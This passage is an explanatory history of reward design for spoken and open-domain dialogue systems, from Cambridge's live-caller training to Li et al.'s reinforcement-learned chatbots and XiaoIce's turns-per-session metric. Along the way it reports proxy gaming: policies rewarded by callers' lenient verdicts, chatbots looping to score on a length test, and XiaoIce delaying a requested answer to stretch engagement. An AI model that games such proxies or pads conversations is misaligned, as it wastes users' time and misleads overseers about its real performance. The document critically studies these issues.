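The Cambridge group's doubts about callers' verdicts came partly from trying to train on them. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues reported training a dialogue manager on live callers without any simulated practice. They hired 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who made 2,960 calls in 24 days to a guide to about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars. Each caller had a random task, such as finding a pub that has a television and allows children, then getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end, callers pressed 1 if they thought they had done the task and 0 if not. That verdict decided whether the system got the 20 points for success in the usual reward.

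Exploring with random moves would annoy live callers, so the system chose moves using GP-SARSA's value estimates and their variances. For each possible move, it drew a random value from the distribution these defined, then made the move with the highest value. It often tried moves it had little evidence about and rarely repeated moves that had clearly gone badly.

The policy was random at first. In one early call, the caller asked whether a pub allowed children and the system replied with the phone number. After the caller said goodbye, it asked them to confirm a search for a French restaurant. About a week later, a caller looking for the same kind of pub got everything they asked for in four turns. After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as with a policy trained on the group's simulator, which had taken several person-years to develop.

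As the experiment continued, performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls. Halfway through, the callers' judgments also stopped tracking the objective measure of success, which was whether the system had provided everything the assigned task required.

| | Random policy | Policy during live training | Policy trained on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
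| Task fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Caller reported success when the task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Caller reported success when it was not | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers recognised failure easily when the system behaved erratically. Once it behaved sensibly, most of them reported success even when something was missing.

This narrows the gap in reward between completed and incomplete calls as the policy improves. With the random policy, a completed call earned on average 20 × (0.80 − 0.26) = 10.8 points more than an incomplete one, before the deduction for turns. The difference was 7.4 points during live training and 5.2 with the simulator-trained policy. Each turn still deducted 1 point, so during live training an extra question had to raise the chance of completion by about 14 percentage points to increase the total reward, instead of the usual 5.

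More calls would not fix this. Gašić and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, reinforcement learning only needs the average reward to be right. Random mistakes average out, but these callers mostly erred towards reporting success. In about 26 per cent of all calls in live training, the caller reported success when the call was incomplete, while in only about 3 per cent the caller reported failure when the call was complete.

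The objective measure can also be wrong. Su and colleagues' tester never heard the restaurant's address because he forgot to ask for it. Marking that call as a failure would penalise the system's good moves for the tester's mistake.

### Training only on calls where both measures agreed

In 2013, the group discarded such calls. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues trained the dialogue manager BUDS on a call only if the caller's verdict matched the objective measure.

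They had first tried this on the 2011 recordings. The two measures agreed in 1,362 of 1,952 calls, and a policy retrained on only those calls did better with simulated callers than one retrained on all 1,952. The test somewhat favoured the filter, because simulated callers never forget their requirements and the simulator defines success as meeting them all.

The 2013 trial tested the filter on people. The measures agreed in 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and this time learning was smooth. The group then had new callers test a policy trained on 1,000 live calls, and they reported success in 96.8 per cent of 410 calls. The success rate was 93.5 per cent for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated calls and 91.2 per cent for one trained on 100,000. The advantage over the better simulator-trained policy is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The results suggest that 1,000 real calls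 can train a better policy than 100,000 simulated ones.

The filter relies on the objective measure, so it is useful for preparing a system with paid callers but not for a public phone line. Callers' verdicts have problems besides politeness. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) write in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that paid callers may worry that an honest answer will affect their pay.

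One way around this is to predict a call's success from the course of the call alone, without asking anybody. Su and colleagues trained a neural network to do this on simulated calls, where the simulator knows whether each goal was met. With 18,000 training calls, its F1 score on new simulated calls was above 0.93, and it still worked reasonably well with 1,000. A policy trained on live callers with this network's predictions as its reward did about as well as one trained with the filter, and its training could use every call.

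However, simulated failures don't look much like real ones. When Su and colleagues plotted both kinds of call, the simulated failures had mostly run to the 30-turn limit. Real callers hung up as soon as they lost patience, so their failed calls could be any length.

### Predicting the caller's verdict

The 2016 system learned from real callers without knowing their goals, and asked them to judge only some of the calls. Its central component was a reward model, trained on human judgements to predict the reward for conversations that nobody had judged. Su and colleagues trained this model and the policy during the same calls.

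The model converts each call into 64 numbers so that it can compare calls of different lengths. For each exchange, the system records 74 numbers: 21 for the type of thing the caller most likely said, 38 that summarise the tracker's probabilities, 14 for the system's move and one for how far the call has got. A recurrent neural network, which handles a sequence one step at a time, processes these lists in both directions and produces 32 numbers per exchange in each direction. Averaging these over the call gives the 64 numbers.

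Su and colleagues trained this encoder together with a second network that reconstructed the original lists from the 64 numbers alone. The smaller the reconstruction error, the more the 64 numbers preserve of what happened. The training used 8,565 recorded calls to the restaurant system and needed no verdicts from callers.

The reward model itself is a Gaussian-process classifier. It assumes that calls with similar encodings tend to have the same outcome, and it measures the similarity of two calls d and d′ as

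k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + noise

Here ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the two encodings, l sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and p sets the overall scale. The noise term allows for mistaken verdicts, so a verdict that contradicts those on similar calls has less effect on the model's predictions. The program estimates l, p and the noise level from the verdicts collected so far.

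For each new call, the classifier produces a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts them into a probability of success:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 1.5. If the model has seen many similar calls, σ² might be 0.2, and the probability is 0.91. If it has seen few, σ² might be 3, and the probability drops to 0.77.

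The system asks the caller for a verdict only if the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. In this example it would ask in the second case but not the first, although μ is the same in both. At the start the model has no verdicts and the probability is 0.5, so the system always asks. Su and colleagues started with a range of 0 to 1 and gradually narrowed it over the first 50 calls, so that the model would collect enough verdicts early on.

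### One call through the loop

In one of the paper's sample calls, on a noisy line, a caller asks for an expensive restaurant in the south of town, and the system offers Gourmet Burger Kitchen. The caller asks for something else, but the system's best guess at the meaning is blank, so it asks whether the caller wants the south. The caller says yes, and the system recommends Frankie and Benny's and gives its address and phone number. The caller then asks for the postcode. The recogniser's top guess is that the caller is asking for the pub's name, and the words "post code" appear only in its fifth guess, but the system still gives the postcode. The caller says goodbye after six turns.

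The encoder turns the six exchanges into 64 numbers, and the classifier compares them with calls that earlier callers have judged. Here it predicted success, and the caller also judged the call a success. If the predicted probability of success is above 0.85, the caller can hang up without answering a question, and the system receives 20 − 6 = 14 points. If the probability had been 0.70, the system would have asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" A yes would also have earned 14 points and given the reward model a new labelled call.

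GP-SARSA then adjusts the values of the moves in the call, including the check on the south, so the next caller gets a slightly different policy. If the changing policy leads to calls unlike any that callers have judged, the variance goes up and the system starts asking for feedback again.

### 454 questions in 2,550 calls

Su and colleagues compared four ways of calculating the reward, keeping the rest of the system the same. For each one, they trained three policies on paid callers, with 500 calls per policy, and averaged the results. They continued training the two most interesting versions to 850 calls. The table shows the percentage of calls that callers reported as successful during two stages of training.

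| Source of the reward | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's verdict, only if the objective measure agrees | 85.0 | not run |
| Neural network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0 | not run |
| Caller's verdict on every call | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Reward model that asks when uncertain | 91.7 | 90.9 |

In the earlier stage, the differences among the last three versions could have been due to chance. The filtered version did worst and needed about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones. In the later stage, the reward model's 3.8-point lead over the caller's verdict was significant.

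The system with the reward model asked callers 454 questions in the 2,550 calls made for the three policies, or about 150 per policy. It did better than the system that asked every caller. Su and colleagues attribute this to the noise term, since a single careless answer affects the reward model less than it affects a policy trained directly on that answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version without the noise term or one that used the model and still asked everybody, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the noise term from the effect of replacing single answers with predictions based on many.

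A bigger limitation is that the callers' verdicts were also the measure of success. The table shows that the reward model was good at producing calls that callers reported as successful, but not whether callers got what their task required. The filtered version may look worse than it was, because the objective measure affected its training but not its score. Su and colleagues also didn't compare their system with a hand-written policy, because they considered such policies impractical for larger domains.

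The noise term can't correct a bias that callers share. If callers gave wrong answers at random, the model could identify an odd answer by comparing it with those on similar calls. But in 2011 most callers with incomplete tasks made the same mistake. If nearly all callers who forget the address report success, the model will confidently predict success for such calls, and the system will stop asking callers about them. The predictions would match what callers report, even if the objective measure counted the calls as failures.

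In 2,096 calls, the system had not relied on the caller's verdict, so those verdicts can be used to check the model's predictions. The predictions matched the verdicts 95 per cent of the time. Predicting success every time would have matched 90 per cent, because callers reported only 204 failures. The model was right whenever it predicted a failure, but it found only 52 per cent of the failures, so the policy received 20 points for each of nearly a hundred calls that the callers considered failed. Su and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of failures to learn from as the policy improves. A reward model trained this way therefore becomes less reliable at finding failures when they are the main thing left to fix.

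The policy and the reward model learned from scratch, as Su and colleagues say, but the encoder was trained on 8,565 earlier calls. In the 2018 paper, they also tried the network trained on simulated calls as the encoder, using its hidden-layer state to represent each call. The reward model learned slightly faster with it, but after 300 calls the two encoders did equally well. A developer without thousands of recorded calls could therefore start from a simulator, though building one takes work too.

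The system met many of the needs of a public phone line because it did not have to know callers' goals, tolerated some careless answers and did not ask most callers for feedback. Its reward depended only on the dialogue's success and length, which Su and colleagues acknowledge may be too simple for many commercial systems.

### Fitting a reward to scored conversations

A yes or no at the end of a call doesn't show which parts of the call went well. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) divided a score for a whole conversation among its individual states. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, assuming the expert acts close to optimally. Their method instead takes scored conversations of any quality and finds rewards for the states that add up as closely as possible to each conversation's score.

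Suppose, for example, that turns either make progress or repeat something, and that there is no discounting. One call has three turns of progress and scores 9, while another has three turns of progress and two repeats and scores 7. The rewards that fit are 3 for progress and −1 for a repeat. With many calls and noisy scores, no set of rewards fits exactly, so the method uses least squares, the same technique as the PARADISE regression. Each state has a list of features φ(s), its reward is θ · φ(s), and the method chooses the weights θ that minimise

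Σᵢ (vᵢ − θ · Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ))²

where vᵢ is the score of conversation i and the inner sum runs over its states. El Asri and colleagues argue that simply awarding the score at the end is not enough, because calls of very different lengths can have similar scores and the same final state.

Scoring conversations takes effort, and a developer could instead imitate good ones. Experiments on small, randomly generated decision problems with 100 states compared the two approaches. With 500 recorded runs, one standard imitation method did as well as the scoring method only if the recorded behaviour was optimal in about 80 per cent of states, and another only if it was optimal in 55 per cent. Recordings of ordinary dialogue systems may well fall short of those levels.

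For a more realistic test they used DINASTI, a collection of 1,734 calls in which people negotiated an appointment and then rated the conversation from 1 to 10. They trained a regression to predict the ratings from the number of turns, rejected utterances, average recognition confidence and task completion. They then used it to score simulated calls and fitted the reward to those scores rather than directly to the callers' ratings.

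The baseline was a hand-written policy that confirmed everything and accepted any slot it valued at 0.5 or more. With rewards fitted to 1,500 simulated calls, the learned policy raised the predicted rating from 8.27 to 8.45 and shortened calls from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but lowered the task completion score from 0.88 to 0.79. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise. That is true only if people would accept worse appointments in exchange for shorter calls, as the regression predicts, and no person used either policy.

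### Expert judges instead of callers

Researchers at Ulm University had earlier worked with the kind of expert ratings that Ultes used for his satisfaction reward. Experts don't have to be polite to the system, and their ratings still follow callers' impressions fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.66 in one trial with 38 users.

Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, predicted these ratings from 52 features that a system can record automatically, so it can estimate quality at any point in a call and react before the caller hangs up. Ultes, Kraus and colleagues (2015), in *Quality-adaptive Spoken Dialogue Initiative Selection And Implications On Reward Modelling*, used the estimate to decide how much initiative to give the caller, which worked better than fixed strategies in tests with simulated callers. Ultes, Miehle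 and Minker (2017) then used the estimate as a reward for learning and found that it worked as well as task success or better, again in simulation.

The reward model still depends on people, but they rate the calls before the system is in use. Su and colleagues object that reliable expert ratings are hard to obtain in practice. Unlike their model, an estimator trained in advance also cannot prompt for a new rating when it encounters a type of call the experts never rated.

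### Comparing two conversations

Su and colleagues also consider asking people which of two dialogues is better. They accept that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores, but conclude that ranking pairs is costly and doesn't scale to real applications. The 850 calls for one of their policies would form about 361,000 pairs. El Asri and colleagues make a similar objection.

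In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (2012), which Su cites for this approach, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami had avoided most of that cost by calculating their pairs from ordinary ratings. Sugiyama's doctoral thesis, *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora* (2016), gives the details. The data were 1,259 conversations in which one person listened attentively to another. Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues had collected them to build a listening agent, a program meant to make people feel heard, with a reward derived from satisfaction ratings. Two annotators rated each conversation on a 7-point scale.

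If one conversation is rated 6 and another 4, the first is preferred. Sugiyama discarded the size of the gap, because the numbers on such a scale reliably show only order. His program starts with a guess at the reward, uses it to score both conversations, and adjusts it whenever they come out in the wrong order. In the main experiment, 700 rated conversations gave 149,515 pairs for training.

The two annotators agreed on which of two conversations was better only 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Sugiyama trained on one annotator's ratings and tested on the other's. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.200 with the second annotator's ratings, almost the same as the 0.211 between the two annotators, but neither correlation is high. On a subset of conversations that the annotators had rated similarly, the correlation between them was 0.817, while the learned reward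 reached only 0.363. He tested the reward only on recorded conversations, so nobody talked to an agent trained on it.

The number of pairs is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, because a developer can derive the pairs from ratings or have people judge only a sample. A live phone line has another problem, because each caller has heard only one of the two calls. Someone else has to judge them, and that person's approval stands in for the callers' satisfaction. Sugiyama's annotators had not taken part in any of the conversations, so they rated how they would have felt as the speaker.

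## Deep reinforcement learning for dialogue generation (2016)

The telephone systems chose each action from a short list, and the main difficulty was choosing well. Around 2015, researchers began building chatbots that learned from millions of lines of dialogue to write replies word by word. These chatbots could respond to anything, but they often answered "I don't know". To fix this with reinforcement learning, researchers needed a reward for conversations that had no task to complete.

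### Chatbots that predicted the next line

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a sequence-to-sequence network at Google on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. The network reads a message one word at a time, condenses it into a list of numbers, then writes a reply one word at a time. Training adjusts it to make the actual next line as probable as possible, an objective called maximum likelihood. Subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the one before.

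Vinyals and Le put 200 questions to the network and to CleverBot, a popular chatbot, and asked four people to choose between the answers. At least three of the four preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60. But the network was inconsistent. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le wrote that they were optimising the wrong objective, because people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch and the network learned only to predict the next line.

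The wrong objective also made the replies dull. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 per cent of replies from a network trained on subtitles. Only 0.45 per cent of the training sentences contained "I don't know". The network overused such replies because, as Gao and colleagues explain, they are plausible answers to almost any question. Dozens of specific answers to a question about someone's age split the probability, while one vague answer always fits. For the question "How old are you?", the network gave "I don't know" an average log-likelihood of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" −1.64, where a figure closer to zero means a more probable reply.

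Li and colleagues' remedy was to score a reply T to a message S by their mutual information, which measures how much each tells you about the other:

score = log P(T | S) − λ log P(T)

The second term penalises replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets how strongly. The same idea can be written with a backward probability, P(S | T), which is the chance of guessing the message from the reply. The question is easier to guess from "Twenty-five" than from "I don't know". They left the training unchanged and used the backward version to re-rank a long list of candidate replies from the ordinary network. Judges preferred the re-ranked replies by a modest margin, although they had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones. Re-ranking also can't help when every candidate is dull.

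### Two copies in conversation

Re-ranking scores each reply separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had chatbots of this kind talk to each other and found that the conversations soon became repetitive. In one, both sides said "See you later" over and over. In another, one agent gave its age as 16, the other replied "16?", and the two then kept accusing each other of not knowing what they were talking about. A reply can be reasonable in itself and still leave the other side with nothing to add, and a network trained to predict the next line has no way to learn this.

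They therefore treated the conversation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the last two turns, the policy is the sequence-to-sequence network, and the action is an entire reply. The number of possible sentences has no limit, so a program can't estimate the value of each one. Li and colleagues used a policy gradient method instead, which adjusts the network's parameters directly. The update for a reply a in a given state is

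∇J = (r − b) · ∇ log P(a | state)

Here r is the reward for the reply and b is a baseline, the reward predicted by a second network. A step along ∇ log P makes the reply more probable, and the factor in front sets the step's size and direction. Replies with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The reward can be any number because the method doesn't calculate how it would change if a word were slightly different.

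Good replies to reinforce are hard to find. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, nearly all of them nonsense. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, could not get policy gradient to work on text when they started from a randomly initialised network. They first trained the network on human text by maximum likelihood. Then they used the reward to train only the last two or three words of each sentence, keeping maximum likelihood for the earlier words, and gradually moved the boundary towards the beginning until the reward covered the whole sentence.

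Li and colleagues followed that schedule in three stages:

1. They trained a network by maximum likelihood on about 80 million pairs of messages and replies from film subtitles.
2. They used policy gradient to train it to write replies with high mutual information, instead of re-ranking a list afterwards.
3. They had two copies of the result talk to each other and trained on the rewards from those conversations.

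In the third stage, the first agent replied to an opening line from the subtitles, the second agent replied to the first, and so on. Conversations started at two turns and grew to five. Longer ones would have taken too much computation, because the program generated five candidate replies at each step. Following up every candidate for five turns would give 3,125 conversations from one opening line. Training scored each reply by the total reward of its conversation, so it favored a plain reply that kept the conversation going over a clever one that stalled it.

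### Three hand-written rewards

The reward for a reply a has three parts. Let x be the agent's previous line and y the line that a answers.

The first part is ease of answering:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log P(s | a)

The sum runs over a hand-made list of eight dull sentences s, such as "I have no idea", and Nₛ is the number of words in s. It penalises the agent for saying something that is likely to get a dull reply, not for saying something dull itself. The probabilities come from the original maximum-likelihood network, which stays fixed while the policy changes.

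The second part is information flow, which discourages an agent from repeating itself:

r₂ = −log cos(hₓ, hₐ)

The network turns each line into a list of numbers h, and the cosine is close to 1 when two lines are similar. The reward is 0 for an exact repeat and rises as the lines diverge. (The formula has no value if the cosine is zero or negative.)

The third part, semantic coherence, is the mutual information score again. It is there to stop the agent from earning the other two rewards with lively nonsense:

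r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log P(a | x, y) + (1/N_y) log P_back(y | a)

P_back is the backward probability, from a second network trained to guess the message from the reply. Li and colleagues set the weights by hand:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Suppose one agent has just said "I don't know you" and the other asks "How old are you?" The table gives scores for two possible replies, using invented figures to show the arithmetic.

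| | "I don't know what you are talking about" | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of a dull answer | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| r₁, ease of answering | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Cosine with the agent's previous line | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| r₂, information flow | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Forward log-probability | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Backward log-probability | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| r₃, coherence | −3.8 | −2.7 |
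| Total reward | −1.67 | −0.72 |

Maximum likelihood uses only forward probability, which is higher for the dull reply, but the full reward is higher for the lively one. With a baseline of −1.20, the lively reply is 0.48 above the baseline and becomes more likely, while the dull reply is 0.47 below it and becomes less likely. More than half of the gap between their rewards comes from the coherence term, which the network had already trained on in the second stage.

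The reward uses no human reactions to the chatbot's replies. It is calculated from the probabilities of two networks trained on subtitles, a similarity formula, and a list of dull sentences and weights supplied by the researchers. People wrote the subtitles, but as dialogue for film characters. Unlike the simulated callers that trained the telephone systems, neither agent here has a goal.

### Longer conversations and a preference for them

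Li and colleagues compared the result with the ordinary network and with the mutual-information model from 2015. They fed each model 1,000 opening lines and counted the turns until the conversation ended. A conversation ended when an agent gave a dull reply from a list of eight phrases or repeated more than 80 per cent of the words in its own previous line. They also measured variety as the share of distinct words among all words produced. The last column is BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences with the actual next line in the data.

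| Model | Simulated turns | Distinct words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 1.28 |

Crowd workers compared the reinforcement learning model with the mutual-information model. On 500 single replies, they preferred the reinforcement learning model 40 per cent of the time and the mutual-information model 36 per cent, which Li and colleagues don't consider a significant improvement. When asked which reply was easier to respond to, they chose the reinforcement learning model 52 per cent of the time and the mutual-information model 23 per cent. On 200 simulated five-turn conversations, they preferred the reinforcement learning model 72 per cent of the time and the mutual-information model 12 per cent.

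Li and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU score to the training objective, because the model no longer learns to predict the next line. That makes sense for a reply like "Why are you asking?", which is unlikely to match what the film character said. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only to predict the next line had the lowest score of the three. The ranking is probably a poor measure of quality anyway, since each message has a single reference line and the scores are so close to zero on a scale of 100.

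### How far to trust the length result

The increase from 3.40 to 4.48 turns is the weakest of these results because the reward and the length test overlap. The reward discourages replies that invite one of eight dull sentences, and the test ends a conversation when an agent says one of eight dull phrases. Repeating its last line also lowers an agent's reward and ends the conversation. Li and colleagues chose the opening lines for training on the same principle, keeping the 800,000 of 10 million subtitle lines least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". A model that learned to avoid a handful of phrases would do well on the test even if its conversations were no better otherwise.

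Li and colleagues also capped the test conversations at fewer than eight turns, to reduce the risk of counting circular ones. In one conversation they show, the two agents keep asking each other's name and age, and both keep answering that they are called Daniel and are twelve. Neither agent repeats its own previous line, so the reward doesn't penalize the loop, and a conversation like this would run to the cap and count as one of the best. They attribute such cycles to the model's short memory, which covers only the last two turns.

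The judges' preference for whole conversations is much better evidence, since the judges had no list of phrases. But the model used for comparison was prone to repeating "See you later" forever, which made it easy to beat over five turns and hard to beat in one. The judges also only read conversations between two programs. Nobody talked to the chatbot, so we can't tell from the 72 per cent whether people would enjoy talking to it or come back for more. Li and colleagues noticed that the trained model tends to end its turn with a question. That keeps another copy of the model talking, but a person may tire of being questioned.

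Li et al. didn't report results for versions trained with only one or two of the three rewards, so it isn't clear which of them mattered, or whether the weights did. They also acknowledged the larger problem that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and wrote that ideally the system would receive "real rewards from humans".

### A learned judge of what sounds human

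In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) replaced the three reward formulas with a second network, the discriminator. It reads a message and a reply and estimates the probability that a human wrote the reply, which becomes the chatbot's reward. Training alternates between the two networks, with the discriminator trained to distinguish human replies from generated ones and the chatbot trained to produce replies that the discriminator rates as human. The discriminator could easily detect a chatbot that always said "I don't know", because people don't always say it, so the method needs no hand-written list of dull phrases.

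The method also assigned credit more finely than the basic policy gradient update. If the chatbot answers "What's your name?" with "I don't know", the basic update lowers the probability of all three words equally, even though "I" is a good first word. Li and colleagues scored each partial sentence by having the chatbot finish it five times, running the discriminator on the five results and using their average score as the reward for the words so far.

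Training was fragile. If the chatbot got worse for a while, the discriminator classified all its replies as machine-written and gave them low scores, so the chatbot had no good example to learn from. Li and colleagues fixed this by mixing in ordinary training on human replies.

Judges preferred the new chatbot's single replies 62 per cent of the time and the mutual-information model's 18 per cent. In simulated three-turn conversations, they preferred the new chatbot 72 per cent of the time and the older model 10 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is better than the hand-written one, since the 2016 model had improved whole conversations but not single replies. This is probably right, but the evidence is indirect because the new chatbot and the 2016 model were not tested against each other. The new chatbot's replies also remained easy to recognise. A separate network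 trained to detect generated replies was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for one version of the mutual-information model and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Sounding human is also a different goal from pleasing users. The discriminator learned from film subtitles, with no data on people's opinions of the chatbot. Li and colleagues also kept some hand-written preferences outside the reward. Before training, they deleted replies shorter than five words and gave generic sentences less weight.

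Other researchers kept writing rewards by hand. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot talk to a fixed copy of itself. They rewarded it for positive sentiment, asking questions and staying on the subject, and penalized repetition and toxic language. They limited conversations to seven lines because longer ones drifted off topic. They argued that a reward for a whole conversation is hard to trace to single words when the model chooses each from a vocabulary of 20,000. One part of their network therefore chooses a compact description of the whole reply, another part writes the words, and both learn from the reward. Their evaluation improved on earlier ones by having people chat live with the bots about anything they liked. People rated the new method above the standard models, but these ratings were collected after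 training and were not used in the reward.

### Learning from the person on the other side

Meanwhile, other researchers had put a person in the training loop. Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) starts from the observation that almost any reply in a conversation contains information about how well the last remark went. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) tested this at Facebook in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, using a program that answers questions about films. Paid workers asked the questions and commented on the answers in their own words. For example, when the program gave a genre as the writer of *Coraline*, the worker pointed out that it was a genre and suggested two names.

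The program learned from these comments by trying to predict them from the question and its own answer, so it needed no numerical reward. To predict whether the teacher would say "that's right" or "no, that's a genre", it had to work out whether the answer fit the question, and this knowledge also helped it answer questions.

Li and colleagues first trained the program on 1,000 questions with known answers, then collected comments on its answers to 10,000 more. They tested it on about 8,000 others:

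| Training signal for the 10,000 extra answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Reward of 1 for each correct answer | 37.5% |
| Comments | 43.1% |
| Comments and rewards | 44.1% |

The comments helped more than twice as much as the rewards, probably in part because the reward method learns only from correct answers, while a comment on a wrong answer often contains the right one.

Learning from comments could also fail once the program was nearly always right. In simulated tests with a scripted teacher, accuracy reached 100 per cent in the third round of training and fell to 30 per cent in the fourth. Nearly all the comments were praise by then, so the program learned to predict the same comment whatever the answer. Giving equal weight to each type of comment fixed this. Su's reward model for the Cambridge restaurant guide had similarly run short of examples of failure.

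The experiment provides less evidence about open conversation, because film questions have right answers. The workers were given those answers and told to comment on every reply and vary their wording. A person chatting for fun has no such answers to check replies against and may not bother to correct anything.

Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used human feedback to train a chatbot for open conversation. The chatbot shows the user five possible replies to each message, and the user either picks the best by typing one character or writes a better one. The network then trains on that reply as if it had come from the original data. Strictly, this is supervised learning with a person choosing the examples, and the network learns nothing from the replies the user rejects.

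After one person had trained the chatbot on 200 messages, five judges rated it 14 to 21 per cent better than the untrained version on three of four measures, which included whether its replies invited the user to continue. The test messages were rewordings of the training messages, so the result shows that the chatbot could retain one person's preferences and generalise them slightly. Asghar and colleagues then had a trainer teach three copies to be cheerful, gloomy or rude, with 100 messages each, and the rude copy replied "Buzz off" when asked how it felt.

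## Microsoft XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

Microsoft launched the social chatbot XiaoIce in China on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million chat groups. It was serving millions of people while researchers were testing reply-writing networks on a few hundred judgements at a time. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how it works. Two of its writers had also helped write an earlier overview, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018). Zhou, Li and colleagues worked at Microsoft, so the figures on how well XiaoIce did come from the people who built it.

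The team based the chatbot's personality on a study of its users. It collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young women, so for the messaging service WeChat the team designed an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. The character appealed to men too, and many in China called XiaoIce their "virtual girlfriend", according to KrASIA's *Microsoft’s Xiaoice chatbot to become its own company in China*.

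XiaoIce could report the weather and play songs, but its main purpose was to be a companion with whom people form a long-term emotional bond. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the chats of one man who averaged more than one session a day over about nine weeks. At first he asked what XiaoIce could do. Two weeks later he was talking about a Japanese comic, and by the fourth week he wanted to know what kind of boys girls like. In session 71 he told XiaoIce that a woman had just turned him down.

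### Counting turns over months

The XiaoIce team measured success in conversation-turns per session (CPS). Shum and colleagues sort conversational systems by the CPS a designer should expect: 1 for web search, 1 to 3 for a personal assistant, 3 to 7 for completing a task, and 10 or more for a social chatbot. In their view, a search engine should need only one step, while a social chatbot should keep users "continuously engaged if possible".

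In one sample chat from Shum and colleagues, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. XiaoIce has the answer but replies with something else to extend the conversation, gives the time at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. They present this as a way to understand the user better. Under the telephone agents' reward, each of those turns would have lost the system a point.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that useless replies can raise CPS, since "I don't understand, what do you mean?" prompts the user to send another message. They argue that this fails in the long run, because few people return to a bot that always gives bland replies. They therefore average CPS over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months, and also track the number of active users.

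Averaging CPS over months detects only part of the problem. Suppose 100 people each have one 10-turn chat a day for 30 days, so CPS is 10. The developer then adds bland prompts that stretch every chat to 14 turns, and 90 of the 100 people quit after the first day. Sessions for the month fall from 3,000 to 390 and turns from 30,000 to 5,460, but CPS rises to 14. The average doesn't include the chats that people would have had if they had stayed. It falls if the remaining users get bored and chat for less time, but the departures show up only in the user count.

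Zhou and colleagues explain "active users" as "subscribed users". If they mean that literally, the user count includes people who have stopped talking to XiaoIce without unsubscribing.

### A decision process on paper

Zhou and colleagues describe social chat as a hierarchical Markov decision process (MDP). A top-level policy chooses a skill, such as general chat, music or ticket booking, and that skill chooses the replies until control returns to the top level. Each skill is formally an option, an action that lasts for several steps. The reward comes from the user's responses, and the aim is to find the policies and skills that maximize expected conversation turns per session (CPS).

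In one example, a user is nervous about singing in a company contest. XiaoIce starts with general chat, changes to music in the fourth turn, and mentions that its idol is Ashin, a singer in the band Mayday. In turn 15 it sends the user one of Ashin's songs, and in turn 18 it offers a reminder to buy tickets when a concert comes up. Each change of skill is a top-level action. Mentioning Ashin might not interest the user, but the user's reaction reveals their tastes, which could lead to more conversation later.

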